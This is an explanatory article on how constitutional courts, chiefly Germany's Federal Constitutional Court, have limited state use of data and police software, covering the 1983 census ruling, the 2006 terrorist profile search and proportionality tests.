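# Constitutional rights as limits on how states use advanced AI

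## How a court turns a general right into a limit on technology

Constitutional rights, such as liberty, dignity or respect for private life, are guarantees that a country's highest law gives individuals against the state. Since 1983, when German judges blocked parts of a national census, courts in several countries have used these guarantees to limit what governments do with information technology, though few of the texts they applied mention computers. The courts have ruled on police databases, spyware, biometric identity schemes, facial recognition and, more recently, police software that may include machine learning.

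Judges can turn a general right into a limit on technology through constitutional review, the power to test a statute or an official act against the constitution and set it aside if it fails. In Germany a specialised court, the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, exercises this power, while in the United States ordinary courts do so when deciding ordinary cases. Two international courts do comparable work in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

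A German case usually begins with a constitutional complaint. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *What is a constitutional complaint?*, anyone can lodge one by claiming that an act of parliament, an authority or another court violated one of their fundamental rights. The court receives more than 5,000 complaints a year. It acts only when someone applies to it, according to its *Types of proceedings*, so a good deal depends on who complains and how well they argue. Organised litigants bring some of the technology cases; the GFF, a German civil liberties group, has lodged several complaints against police data analysis.

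People under secret surveillance may never learn that the police analysed their data, so they have no specific act to challenge in court. German complainants can therefore challenge the statute itself. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), a judgment on police software in the states of Hesse and Hamburg, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Hamburg power that the police had never used. It left large questions undecided, including whether the procedural safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems (software that forms or changes its rules through machine learning). The complainants had not made out a case on that point.

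### Texts older than the computer

The assembly that wrote Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, promulgated it on 23 May 1949, according to the Press and Information Office of the Federal Government's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1994). The European Convention dates from 1950 and the search clause of the US constitution from 1791. The people who wrote these texts knew about house searches and opened letters, but not about advanced AI. Amendment is also slow, and in Germany it requires two thirds of both legislative chambers.

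Some later constitutions do name the technology. Article 35 of Portugal's constitution, as published on the *Constitution of the Portuguese Republic* page of the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), gives citizens access to computerised data about themselves. It also forbids computerised storage of information on matters such as political convictions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin, with exceptions that include express consent. Such a clause quickly settles the cases its drafters foresaw. It helps less when a program guesses someone's religion from travel records, because nobody entered a religion in a file. A judge would then have to interpret much as a German judge does.

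German judges work from two short provisions of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Article 1(1) makes human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Article 2(1) gives every person the right to develop their personality freely, as long as they do not violate other people's rights, the constitutional order or the moral law. Article 1(3) makes the basic rights directly applicable law that binds the legislature, executive and judiciary. The wording here follows the translation on Legislationline, an online collection of laws.

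The judges derive a general right of personality from the two sentences together. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008), a ruling on state spyware, describes this right as protecting aspects of personality that no specific freedom covers but that matter just as much to who a person is. More specific rights are based on it. The best known is informational self-determination, a person's right to decide in principle on the disclosure and use of their personal data.

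The right rests on both Article 2(1) and human dignity. Article 2(1) lets the state restrict the right if it can justify doing so. Dignity allows no restrictions, so the Federal Constitutional Court treats a "core of private life", which includes a person's feelings and highly personal reflections, as absolute, meaning that no public interest can justify intruding on it. Outside that core, the court weighs the person's privacy against the state's reasons for intruding.

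The European Court of Human Rights starts from a different text, Article 8 of the European Convention, which guarantees respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. It permits interference only if it accords with the law and is necessary in a democratic society for a listed aim such as public safety. Data protection is not a separate Convention right, but the court has developed it from the words "private life". *Data protection* (2025), the court's guide to its own case law, traces that development from a Swedish case of 1987. Data generally come within Article 8 when an authority gathers them on a particular person, records them systematically or permanently, or analyses them to identify someone. In a Swiss case of 2018, sparse details that investigators had picked up by coincidence fell outside it.

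The EU Charter is newer, and courts can apply it to technology with less interpretation. Article 7 repeats the guarantee of private life, and Article 8 adds an express right to the protection of personal data, including a rule that processing must serve "specified purposes" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2007). India's constitution has neither clause, but in 2017 the Indian Supreme Court found a right to privacy in Article 21, which protects life and personal liberty, and tied it to human dignity. American courts instead begin by asking whether a government act was a "search".

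### Four steps to a new right

The German spyware judgment of 2008 is the clearest example of judges turning a general phrase into a rule about machines. North Rhine-Westphalia had authorised its domestic intelligence service to break into computers secretly. The judges set out their reasoning in four steps, lettered a to d.

1. **A general guarantee.** The judges began with the general right of personality and gave it a gap-filling function: it exists partly to meet new risks that come with scientific and technical progress or with social change.
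2. **A new technical danger.** Computers had become central to many people's lives. They also generate large amounts of data that their users never chose to create. Once a machine is on a network, outsiders can get in, often unnoticed, and an average user may have no workable defence.
3. **A gap in the specific rights.** Telecommunications privacy covers messages in transit, but not what sits on the disk afterwards. The inviolability of the home covers rooms, whereas a laptop moves about and an intruder who arrives over the network never enters the room. Informational self-determination, the judges held, did not fully meet the danger either, because one intrusion into a whole system can yield so much that the state need collect nothing further.
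4. **A named right that fills the gap.** The court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, the IT-system right for short.

A court can take the fourth step without naming a new right. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court relied on the existing right to informational self-determination, found that an established safeguard might no longer be enough against automated analysis, and added a stricter test for more intrusive kinds of analysis.

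Cannataci wrote in *Lex personalitatis technology driven law* that the court had "virtually established a new right" in 2008. A sceptic would question the third step, the finding of a gap in existing rights, because a new right is unnecessary if existing ones already cover the danger. The judges found the gap by treating informational self-determination as a defence against isolated acts of data collection, a narrower reading than the one they had given two paragraphs earlier. Still, under the new right, compromising the machine now counts as an interference (any state act that restricts a protected right and so needs justification), because that intrusion opens the way to spying on everything else.

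### Proportionality

A right of this kind allows the state to act only if it can justify the action, first by pointing to a clear statute and then by passing the test of proportionality.

Suppose a city of half a million people wants to record the card number, stop and time of every bus journey and keep the records for two years, so that the police can trace suspects and witnesses after assaults, and a statute allows this. Storing the records is probably enough by itself to interfere with the right to private life, because the European Court of Human Rights treated merely storing mobile phone subscribers' names and numbers as an interference, though a rather limited one.

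A court first asks whether the aim is legitimate, and preventing and solving assaults plainly is. Next, the measure must be suitable, which means only that it helps achieve the aim; German judges give legislators wide discretion on this. Then it must be necessary, so the court looks for a milder measure that would work equally well. Keeping the records for one week would be milder, but it would not work equally well because it would not help a victim who reports an assault after a month. The two-year scheme therefore passes this step.

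Finally, the court decides whether the harm to the right outweighs the value of the aim, a test called proportionality in the strict sense. German judges assess how severe an interference is by considering how many people it affects, whether they gave any cause for it, how secret it is, and whether it lets the state build a profile of someone's movements. Nearly all the passengers here have done nothing to attract police attention, and two years of journeys show where a passenger sleeps, which clinic she visits and whether she goes to a mosque on Fridays. A court would therefore very likely reject the law. It might well uphold a new version that kept journey records for only one week and allowed searches only after serious violence and on a judge's order.

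In the real cases too, the 2008 spyware law and the 2023 data analysis laws passed the tests of aim, suitability and necessity but failed the final weighing. The Federal Constitutional Court had taken the security argument seriously up to that point. In 2008 it ranked the security of the state and its population equally with other constitutional values of high standing.

An old objection to the last stage is that no common scale measures privacy against safety, so judges decide the case by their own sense of how much each matters. The objection has some merit. In practice, the German court has responded by turning the results of its weighing into conditions that a legislature can copy into a statute and an official can check.

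### Thresholds and purposes

The most important of those conditions is the threshold for interference, meaning the facts that must exist before the state may use a power. In criminal investigations, the threshold is usually a suspicion that someone has committed an offence. For prevention, German police law traditionally requires a specific danger, meaning that in the individual case, identifiable people will probably cause harm within a foreseeable time unless the state steps in.

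Intrusive covert surveillance may start somewhat earlier, once there is an identifiable danger. Known facts must show what type of incident might occur and that it would occur within a foreseeable time. They must also point to particular people, known well enough for the authorities to aim the surveillance mostly at them. General experience is not enough, so the police chief in the bus example could not rely on knowing that assaults cluster on Saturday nights. Solid evidence that a known man is preparing to attack passengers at the central station next week would establish an identifiable danger.

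The more seriously a measure interferes with a right, the higher the threshold for using it must be. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 judgment, a serious interference requires both an identifiable danger and a threat to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, limb or liberty. Either condition is enough for a less serious interference. Legislators can therefore write a broad power with a high threshold, or set a lower threshold and narrow the data and methods that the police may use.

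Thresholds limit when the state may collect data, and purpose limitation restricts how it may use the data afterwards. The state may use data for a new purpose only if a separate legal basis permits it and the new use has its own justification. In the German version, an authority may reuse its data for the same task and to protect the same interests, even just as a lead, without meeting the original threshold again. If the purpose changes and the data came from intrusive surveillance, the judges apply a test called the "hypothetical recollection" of the data, which asks whether the constitution would allow the state to collect the information again, by comparably intrusive means, for the new purpose.

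Suppose the tax office asks for the bus records to check whether a man lives at the address on his tax return. A court would probably not let tax officials track his movements for two years to settle that, so they should not get the same information second-hand. The rule is stricter for material from bugged homes or hacked computers, where every new use requires at least an identifiable danger of its own.

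### What a court can order

When a German statute fails constitutional review, the court normally declares it void, and the state loses the power the statute granted. The court can instead declare the statute incompatible with the constitution, which can leave it in force for a time. Judges do this when sudden invalidity would endanger exceptionally important public interests, and they can set conditions that apply in the meantime.

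In its 2023 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court declared Hamburg's provision void immediately, since nothing suggested that Hamburg's police meant to use it soon. In Hesse, the police were using their platform in about 14,000 cases a year, some 12,000 of them under the provision at issue. The court let that provision run until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but required suspicion of a particularly serious offence, an expectation of similar offences, and written reasons in each case. It also counted in Hesse's favour that the state had not used the law's more far-reaching possibilities. Even so, a state has a better claim to keep a system running temporarily if its police already depend on it.

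Neither declaration brings the complainant any money, because the German court cannot award damages. It cannot start a prosecution either. The Strasbourg court, by contrast, may award compensation when it finds a violation, but the state has to change its own law. The Luxembourg court can annul EU legislation, and American judges often keep evidence from an unconstitutional search out of the trial.

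### What AI changes

All of these tools rest on the assumption that gathering information is the hard part and that people are needed to make sense of it. The Federal Constitutional Court observed in 2023 that purpose limitation dates from a time when humans did most of the reviewing and linking of data, which limited what the state could learn. Automation is meant to remove that limit. The judges accepted this aim as legitimate, but automation also lets the state draw new and sometimes intimate knowledge from data it already holds lawfully, with little effort and without the fresh collection that would trigger the usual threshold. Software could sort all half a million passengers in two years of bus records by the clinics they seem to visit, where a detective could follow only a few. Self-learning systems can also refine the search profiles that officers give them or create new ones, and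 it may then be hard for anyone, including a judge, to check why the system picked out a particular person.

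## Germany 1983: the census and control over personal data

Much of the German law on police software goes back to a dispute over a census that parliament had ordered for spring 1983. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld the census questions but struck down most of the rules for passing the answers to other authorities. It also recognised informational self-determination as part of the general right of personality. The Indian Supreme Court later took up the idea, and the German court extended it to automated data analysis in 2023.

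The 1983 census ruling built on two older decisions. The first, the Elfes judgment (Federal Constitutional Court, 1957), concerned Wilhelm Elfes, a former mayor and critic of the government's defence policy whose passport officials had refused to renew. The Basic Law's article on free movement covers only travel inside Germany, so the judges based the freedom to leave the country on Article 2(1), reading "free development of one's personality" as freedom of action in the broadest sense. Any law that complies with the constitution can restrict this freedom, and Elfes lost. But anyone whose actions a statute restricted could now ask the court whether that statute was constitutional. Some legal scholars thought such wide limits made the right meaningless. The judges answered that they would still test each law against human dignity and the constitution's other basic values.

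The second decision concerned the microcensus, a compulsory survey of one per cent of the population that covered where people had gone on holiday, for how long and in what kind of accommodation. A woman in Bavaria had refused to answer its 60 questions and went to court over a fine of 100 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969) held that the state would violate human dignity if it compulsorily registered and catalogued a person's entire personality, even for anonymous statistics. But the court found the questions lawful because holiday trips were conduct in the outside world and not part of the intimate sphere. The test therefore depended mainly on how private the information was, until the court changed it in 1983.

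### The census and the boycott

The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed the 1983 Census Act unanimously. The last census was in 1970, and the government wanted new figures to plan housing, transport and labour policy. Bavaria alone had found more than a hundred legal provisions that referred to population figures. The government did not present the census as a security measure.

Everyone had to state, among other things, their religious affiliation, main source of income, qualifications, employer's address, and how they got to work and how long it took. Householders also had to describe their heating, and tenants had to state their rent. People who refused could be fined. Section 9 of the census Act allowed local authorities to use the answers to correct their population registers, and statistical offices to pass individual records, without names, to other authorities.

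Opposition to the census came late and grew quickly. The historian Larry Frohman describes a boycott movement that seemed to come from nowhere in January and February 1983. His *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted* (2012) reports a survey for the Interior Ministry that autumn, in which 45 per cent of the population, and 30.7 per cent of supporters of the governing conservative parties, disagreed that everyone should complete the form. Half of those questioned opposed the census because they feared misuse of their data. The protesters often compared the census with the Nazi state's registration of its victims, but Frohman argues that computers and linked databases influenced the protest more directly.

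The lawyer Marion Albers gives as a further reason that the law of the time regulated what officials decided and did but hardly covered the information they kept, and citizens had little means of finding out about errors. Protesters marched under slogans such as "My data belong to me", and the court received more than a thousand constitutional complaints (Albers 2024, *Zensus, Digitalisierung und Pfadänderungen im Datenschutz*).

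On 13 April 1983, two weeks before census day, the court suspended the census. *Einstweilige Anordnung gegen das Volkszählungsgesetz* (1983), a reprint of the interim order by the Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group, shows that the judges compared the harm from two possible mistakes rather than trying to predict who would win. If the census went ahead and the complaints later succeeded, the state would have violated the rights of everyone obliged to answer, and it could not undo the use of data it had already passed on. If they stopped the census and the complaints failed, the state could still hold it later, though it might lose most of the roughly 100 million marks it had spent on preparations.

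All eight judges wanted to suspend the rules on passing on data. Five also wanted to stop the collection because they could not yet rule out that merely collecting and storing the answers for automatic processing violated the constitution.

### How the judges built the right

The specific freedoms that the complainants had also relied on did not help them. The inviolability of the home protects against officials entering a flat, but not against questions about the rent. Freedom of expression protects opinions, and census answers are facts. Freedom of faith includes a right to keep quiet about one's religion, but the constitution makes an exception for statistical surveys ordered by statute. That left the general right of personality. An annotation in freiheitsfoo's *Census Act, BVerfGE 65, 1* (2013), an English translation of the judgment, connects this step with Elfes because the judges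 used the fallback right in Article 2(1) when there was no specific right against data collection.

Earlier rulings had already implied that people may decide how much of their personal life to disclose. According to Albers, a 1971 expert report for the Interior Ministry by Wilhelm Steinmüller and colleagues had also proposed a right under the same name, the "right to informational self-determination". Their version covered what a person discloses, while the court's also covers what others do with the data afterwards.

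The judges first explained that, with computers, officials no longer had to gather paper files by hand. They could store details about a person indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds from anywhere, and combine them with other data collections into a partial or nearly complete profile. The person could not adequately check whether the profile was accurate or control who used it.

The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them find it harder to make free decisions. If they worry that someone may record unusual behaviour and keep the record, they will try not to stand out. In the judges' example, someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration or joins a citizens' initiative might give up the freedoms of assembly and association, although no law forbids using them.

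The judges also counted this as a loss to everyone else, because a democracy depends on citizens who act and take part. This matters for proportionality, because a court that weighs one person's privacy against a benefit to the whole population will usually find the privacy interest small. If surveillance also weakens democratic life, there is a public interest in limiting it as well.

The judges concluded that the free development of personality requires protection against unlimited collection, storage, use and sharing of personal data. They wrote that personal information also reflects social life, so people do not own the facts about themselves and must accept restrictions on this protection that serve an overriding public interest. Each restriction needs a clear statute and must be proportionate, and the legislature must add organisational and procedural safeguards.

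The 1983 judges then dropped the idea that some data are too trivial to protect. The 1969 judges had asked how intimate a question was, but the 1983 judges considered what the state wanted the data for and what it could link them to, including uses that technology might make possible later. For instance, the census asked about working hours and travel time. Someone could combine these seemingly harmless details with an address to work out when a flat is probably empty.

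For data that remain linked to a person, the legislature must state the purpose precisely, and authorities may not stockpile data for purposes not yet defined. They may collect only what they need, and the law must protect the data against other uses, even when one authority asks another for help. The judges also called for duties to inform people and delete data, and for independent data protection officers. They relaxed purpose limitation for the census because planners cannot know in advance every question they will want statistics to answer, and required strict confidentiality and early anonymisation instead. Albers points out that the rules for data linked to a person were not needed to decide the case, although they became important far beyond it.

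### What fell and what stood

The judges upheld the census questions. They accepted that a voluntary sample would produce too many errors, and they did not consider linking existing registers a milder method, because officials would first have to create ways of matching records to individuals. But they required the legislature to add safeguards. Officials had to tell people their rights in writing, keep names and addresses separate from the answers, and delete the names and addresses as soon as possible. Census takers could not work close to their own homes, where they might learn private details about their neighbours.

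The judges held section 9(1), on correcting the population registers, void because it combined statistics with ordinary administration, two purposes they considered generally incompatible. Registration offices had to share their data with other authorities, so people answering the census could not foresee where their answers would end up. The Act forbade using these data to take measures against individuals, but the judges found that protection too weak. They also objected on practical grounds that people who do not trust the confidentiality of a census may answer falsely, which makes the statistics unreliable.

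The court also struck down the rules allowing transfers to federal and state authorities, and to municipalities for planning. The Act excluded names from these transfers, but officials could still easily identify people from the remaining data, and the Act did not make clear whether they could use the records for administration. The court upheld only the rule on transfers for scientific research, because it excluded both names and addresses.

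The court had stopped a data flow but left the state free to try again. The government also did not carry out the microcensus surveys of 1983 and 1984 in view of the judgment, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung einer Repräsentativstatistik über die Bevölkerung* (1985), a government bill. freiheitsfoo's *Volkszählung 1983 / 1987* dates the full census, held under a revised law, to 25 May 1987. Opponents organized a second boycott and pasted stickers over the official posters, as the Los Angeles Times' *West Germany Can’t Count on Citizenry at Census Time* reported. By then the government had adopted some of the court's language. The Statistisches Bundesamt's *Volkszählung 87*, a brochure for the count, carried the motto that statistics depend on the trust of the people questioned.

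The ban on feeding census answers back into the registers has lasted. Albers notes that the law for the 2022 census contains one, and that this census drew little protest. One of the judges' assumptions is now less secure. In 1983 they found no risk of personality profiles, but said they would have decided differently if officials could link census answers to other authorities' records, for example through a uniform personal identifier. A 2021 statute provides for such an identifier across many public registers, with safeguards, and the plan is for the 2031 census to rely entirely on registers.

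### Data as property

One criticism is that the right treats data as if they were belongings. Albers argues that the court took ways of thinking designed for freedom of action and property and applied them to information, assigning each person "their" data and treating nearly every step of processing as an interference. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of the court, makes a similar point in *A Proteção Jurídica Fundamental da Confidencialidade e da Integridade dos Sistemas Técnicos* (2021), the translation of a 2008 lecture. He says that the idea of data as belongings fits badly where data describe several people at once, and worse where the information comes from combining one person's data with other people's. For example, a record of a phone call concerns both callers, and it is hard to say whose it is.

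The court partly answered this objection in the judgment itself, where it expressly denied that people have absolute control over their data. It has also moved away from the idea of data as property in disputes between private parties. According to Albers, since 2019 it has given people in such disputes a say in how and in what context others use their data, but no general power to decide. In cases against the state, it has largely kept the 1983 version of the right.

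The criticism has less force there, because the state may still interfere if it can justify doing so, and an authority with powers of compulsion can reasonably be required to give that justification. The problem of combined data is more serious. When software infers something about one person from the records of thousands of others, a right to decide about one's own data gives that person little to refuse.

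### The deterrent effect

Much of the judgment depends on the judges' prediction that uncertainty will make people give up lawful activities. The passage cites earlier rulings but no research on behaviour. A critic can fairly ask how many people would stay away from a demonstration, and what kind of record would keep them away.

The available figures help only a little, because they concern willingness to answer a census. According to the Humanistische Union's *Volkszählung und innere Sicherheit*, 40 per cent of people in Dortmund did not take part in a trial run in April 1986. Shortly before the real count, more than 40 per cent of citizens were worried about the security of their data, by the interior minister's account. Yet even the Humanistische Union conceded in its hostile assessment, *Volkszählung 1987*, that the state had collected data from surely more than 90 per cent of citizens.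 Many people who distrusted the census must have filled in the form anyway, when the alternative was a fine.

None of this measures whether people avoid political activity. The protest of 1983 is only weak evidence against the prediction. People who feared registration organised openly in one of the largest movements in the Federal Republic's history, but anyone too frightened to join would not have been visible. Hoffmann-Riem contrasts the mass opposition to the census with people's later readiness to disclose very private details on social networks and to loyalty-card schemes. That contrast weakens any general claim that people guard their data, but it provides less evidence about how they respond to the state, which can fine or arrest them. A direct test would compare turnout at demonstrations among similar people, only some of whom had learned that the police were keeping a list.

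The right does not depend entirely on whether people change their behaviour. A false entry in a profile can harm someone who never changed theirs, and the judges gave people's lack of control over such profiles as a separate reason for the right. The judges also made a narrower prediction about census answers, and the refusals in Dortmund are at least consistent with it.

Courts often have to decide before anyone can collect good evidence, and in the interim order the judges made the state bear the consequences of that uncertainty. This was reasonable when those were mainly a late census and some wasted money. It would be harder to justify if the measure were preventing killings, so evidence on deterrence matters more in the security cases than it did here.

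### Permission by statute

The most damaging criticism concerns how legislatures used the right rather than the right itself. The state needs a statute to collect data, but in most cases passing one is enough. Steinke argues in *Radikal wie Karlsruhe*, written in 2008, that parliaments used this requirement to give existing practices a legal basis and to add new powers, such as video surveillance of public places. He cites Spiros Simitis, a leading data protection scholar, who called the judgment a Pyrrhic victory. Steinke also thinks the judgment calmed the opposition, since many protesters were satisfied and critics of surveillance began to ask whether a measure was legal rather than whether it was right.

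In the 1970s the West German police began matching databases by computer, mapping the relations between members of the radical left and logging the movements of people they were watching. No law authorised or prohibited these practices, according to Frohman (2015) in *Datenschutz, the Defense of Law, and the Debate over Precautionary Surveillance*. Before the census judgment, Bremen was the only state whose police law had rules on data processing. Karl Krampol, a senior Bavarian official, urged the interior ministers to resist the trend towards treating every police use of information as an intrusion that needed legal authority.

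The census judgment forced every state to revisit its police law. The interior ministers' model draft of March 1986 made taking precautions against future crimes part of the police's basic task and regulated the collection of data for that purpose. Frohman concludes that the resulting laws both authorised and limited precautionary surveillance. By 2015, provisions on personal information made up more than half the text of the laws governing the police and intelligence agencies.

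Still, the police had been matching databases before any statute allowed it. Without a statute, people who never learned that the police were watching them had nothing to challenge in court. Steinke himself accepts that authorities can no longer start collecting data as they please. Police powers grew after 1983, but this does not show that the judgment caused the growth, because nobody can say how much surveillance Germany would have had without it.

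A statute limits the police only if judges are willing to reject some statutes. Steinke calls proportionality a blunt sword whenever the legislature can name an important enough aim. Hoffmann-Riem in effect replies by listing several powers to access data that the court had by 2008 found unconstitutional, either in themselves or in how authorities used them. They included the automatic recording of number plates and the computerised search for terrorist suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

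## Germany 2006: computer searches for terrorist suspects

The computer search for terrorist suspects was the first direct test of informational self-determination against the threat of terrorism. In the autumn of 2001 the state wanted to find people who might be preparing mass murder, whereas in 1983 it had wanted figures for planning. In its *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), the Federal Constitutional Court held by six votes to two that courts in Düsseldorf had been wrong to approve the search, because a general threat of terrorism did not justify it. Hoffmann-Riem was one of the judges.

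German police call the method *Rasterfahndung*, roughly "grid search". They obtain records from public or private bodies, and a computer picks out everyone who matches a set of traits. The police developed it in the 1970s against the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group. One trait they searched for was paying electricity bills in cash. According to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), such a search led officers to a hideout in Frankfurt, where they arrested a member of the group.

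Some of the attackers of 11 September 2001 had lived in Germany, and investigators feared that more "sleepers" were there, people who live lawfully and inconspicuously until they carry out an attack. Martina Kant reports in *Nothing doing?*, an article published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, that the chief public prosecutor refused to start a nationwide search under the code of criminal procedure. The states searched under their police laws instead. Investigators based the profile on what they knew about the Hamburg cell around Mohammed Atta, one of the hijackers. They looked for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were or had been students, lived in Germany legally and came from one of 26 mostly Muslim countries.

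### From five million records to eight people

The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Beschluss des Ersten Senats vom 4. April 2006* (2006), the unabridged German text of the order, gives the fullest figures, which are for North Rhine-Westphalia. On 2 October 2001 a local judge in Düsseldorf ordered all 396 registration offices in the state, its universities and the central register of foreigners to hand over records on men born between October 1960 and October 1983. The registration offices supplied each man's name, address, religion, marital status, children and tax office, and the universities added what he studied.

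| Stage in North Rhine-Westphalia | Number |
|---|---|
| Records handed over | 5,233,721 |
| Records that matched the profile | 11,004 |
| Records in the federal file in January 2003, after corrections | 9,982 |
| Confirmed matches with another file | 816 |
| Cases that police examined more closely | 72 |
| People against whom police took further measures | 8 |
| Criminal proceedings that followed | 0 |

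The first filter produced 11,004 records, which a courier took to the BKA on 5 October, only three days after the judge's order. More than one in ten should not have been included, for example because the person was a woman or a Christian.

The BKA then compared the rest with other files, such as lists of people with pilot's licences or people who needed security clearance for nuclear sites. Any two matching details, such as a name and a country of birth, counted as a possible hit, so officers in Düsseldorf had to check on screen whether both records described the same man. A confirmed match showed only that a man on the list also held, say, a pilot's licence.

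Across Germany, the police collected data on about 8.3 million people, by Kant's count, and the states sent 31,988 records to the BKA's "sleepers" file. As far as the judges could tell, the search did not expose a single sleeper or lead to charges against anyone. The BKA told them that the search had produced useful leads and that several state investigations had drawn on it. DW's *German Sept. 11 Dragnet Reportedly Ineffective* (2004), citing German television, reported only one investigation, which the authorities later closed. In a classified evaluation quoted by Kant, the BKA conceded that the search had not yet achieved its aim of detecting more sleepers.

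### The arithmetic of rare suspects

A result like this was likely even if there were sleepers to find. Suppose that ten of the 5.2 million men were sleepers, that each record stood for one man, and that the profile caught all ten. Although only about one record in 476 matched the profile, the police would still have had a list of 11,004 names, only ten of them sleepers. A man picked at random from that list would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of being innocent.

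Innocent people outnumber guilty ones so heavily that even a small error rate produces thousands of false matches. If the profile had picked out one-hundredth as many innocent men, about 110 of them would still have been on the list with the ten sleepers. There would have had to be more than 5,500 sleepers in North Rhine-Westphalia for a man on the actual list to be more likely guilty than not. European judges later encountered the same problem in the error rates of airline passenger screening.

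The filter still narrows the search. In the example, it raises the chance of finding a sleeper from one in 523,000 to one in 1,100, and the police never meant to arrest everyone on the list. The BKA had not expected to identify many attackers, but argued that the chance of finding even a few and preventing a serious attack justified the effort. The judges accepted that the method was suitable, although it affects many people and yields useful information in relatively few cases.

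The burden falls on the other 10,994 people, because the police have to investigate them to find out that they are innocent. According to a press report that the judges cited, the Hamburg police invited 140 foreign students to "talks" and asked them to bring tenancy agreements, bank documents, travel papers and proof of any club memberships. The students could refuse, but the police then checked them in other ways.

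### A general threat and a specific danger

The complainant was a Moroccan student at the University of Duisburg, a Muslim born in 1978. The police law of North Rhine-Westphalia allowed a profile search only to avert a "present danger", which normally means that harm has begun or is almost certain to begin very soon. As written, the law was stricter than the constitution turned out to require.

The Düsseldorf courts lowered the required probability of harm by applying an old rule of thumb in police law, that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be. If the police may act on a one in 100 chance that ten people will die, then by proportion they may act on a one in 30,000 chance that 3,000 people will die. The higher regional court concluded that a remote possibility was enough, although it accepted that nobody knew of concrete signs of an attack in Germany. It relied on the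 war in Afghanistan, the Afghan ambassador's threats of retaliation, and 42 people in the state whom the police regarded as supporters or contacts of Osama bin Laden's network. It also found a weak link between the student and the emergency, because the police had listed his nationality as suspicious.

Courts in Frankfurt, Wiesbaden and Berlin applied the usual meaning of "present danger" and found none. The local judges who had first authorised the searches were less demanding. Achelpöhler and Niehaus, in *Data Screening as a Means of Preventing Islamist Terrorist Attacks on Germany*, report that none of them turned down a police application, although higher courts later criticised some applications as speculative. They suggest that these judges got no credit for the work and rarely dealt with police law. One appeal court asked the person appealing for copies of the legal literature because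 its library did not have it. Achelpöhler had a stake in the dispute, as a partner in the firm that represented the Duisburg student, but the split between the courts supports his view that a judge's approval was a weak check.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the statute but rejected the Düsseldorf courts' reading of it. The judges considered the interference serious, above all because nobody on the list had given any cause for suspicion. The police could also demand almost any data held by any public or private body, including a person's religion, and by linking the data could come close to a personality profile. A match exposed people to further investigation, and a search aimed at Muslim foreigners risked stigmatising them. In its 2023 judgment on police data analysis, the court arranged similar factors into a scale of severity.

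Because the interference was so serious, the judges required at least a specific danger to the existence or security of the state or to someone's life, limb or liberty. They did not require a present danger, since a search that waited for one would usually start too late to succeed. But facts must show that harm is likely in the foreseeable future, no matter how grave that harm would be. A long-lasting danger can also qualify if facts prove it, such as signs that people are preparing particular attacks or that people in Germany are standing ready to carry them out.

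The general threat since September 2001 did not meet this test. It had lasted continuously for more than four years, and international tensions that might provoke an attack recur all the time. If such a threat were enough, the police could search whenever they liked. The law limited them to data they needed "for the individual case", so without an individual case they could also demand any data they liked.

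The requirement also makes a search more likely to work, although the judges did not give that as a reason for it. Suppose the police find explosives in a flat in Essen, along with notes showing that two unnamed chemistry students at one university plan to use them within weeks. The police now know that there is someone to find and where to look. If the university has 400 chemistry students, one in 200 of them is guilty, and officers could question them all in a few days.

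### The duty to protect

The strongest security argument in the case was based on the constitution. Article 2(2) of the Basic Law guarantees the right to life and physical integrity, and the court has long held that the state must also protect people against attacks by others. Forbidding a measure meant to save lives may therefore seem an odd way for judges to enforce the constitution.

The majority answered that basic rights are primarily defences against the state, and that the state must fulfil its duty to protect by constitutional means. Otherwise the state could cite that duty to justify any suitable and necessary measure, however harsh, and the last stage of the proportionality test would be pointless. This is a good answer because the state can usually choose between several ways of protecting life, so the duty seldom requires one particular search. The answer would be less convincing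 if the state could show that nothing else would work.

Judge Haas dissented because she thought the majority had the balance wrong. She argued that people can use their freedom only if they are safe, so the search strengthened the freedom even of those whose data the police checked. She considered the interference minor because the men had already disclosed the data, and anyone could learn from their neighbours where they lived or what they studied. She added that the men remained practically anonymous until the police had narrowed the list to fewer than a hundred, and that the number of others on the list did not matter to any one man.

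The dissenting judge was right that the majority had no evidence for its claim that such searches might deter people from using their rights. The profile relied on traits such as sex and on choices made long before, such as a course of study, and recording these seems unlikely to change much of what people do. Her point about numbers is weaker, because a long list usually means the police have little reason to suspect each person on it. The 11,004 men were also not anonymous in any useful sense, since their names went into a federal file of possible terrorists and most stayed there for well over a year.

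Haas also said that the specific-danger requirement would leave the state and the community "largely defenceless" in an important field. She pointed out that this search had taken 20 months, far longer than a specific danger normally allows. Her objection is serious, because a threshold that the police can meet only when it is too late amounts to a ban, but "largely defenceless" was an exaggeration. The computer finished filtering within three days, and the police spent most of the 20 months checking thousands of people whom a vague profile had picked out. With better facts, they would have had far fewer people to check. They could also investigate the 42 suspected contacts by ordinary means. Nobody showed that the search had prevented an attack, though one failed search in 2001 does not prove that every early search would fail.

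Haas's last objection was that elected legislators, who can correct their mistakes by a simple majority, should decide how early the police may act. She added that the court did not need to set a constitutional minimum in this case. But the Federal Constitutional Court normally corrects other courts' readings of ordinary statutes only when they give a law a meaning that even parliament could not have enacted, so the majority had to say what parliament could enact. Haas was still right that the decision took a choice away from legislators, who could not restore it by passing another ordinary law.

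### Four and a half years later

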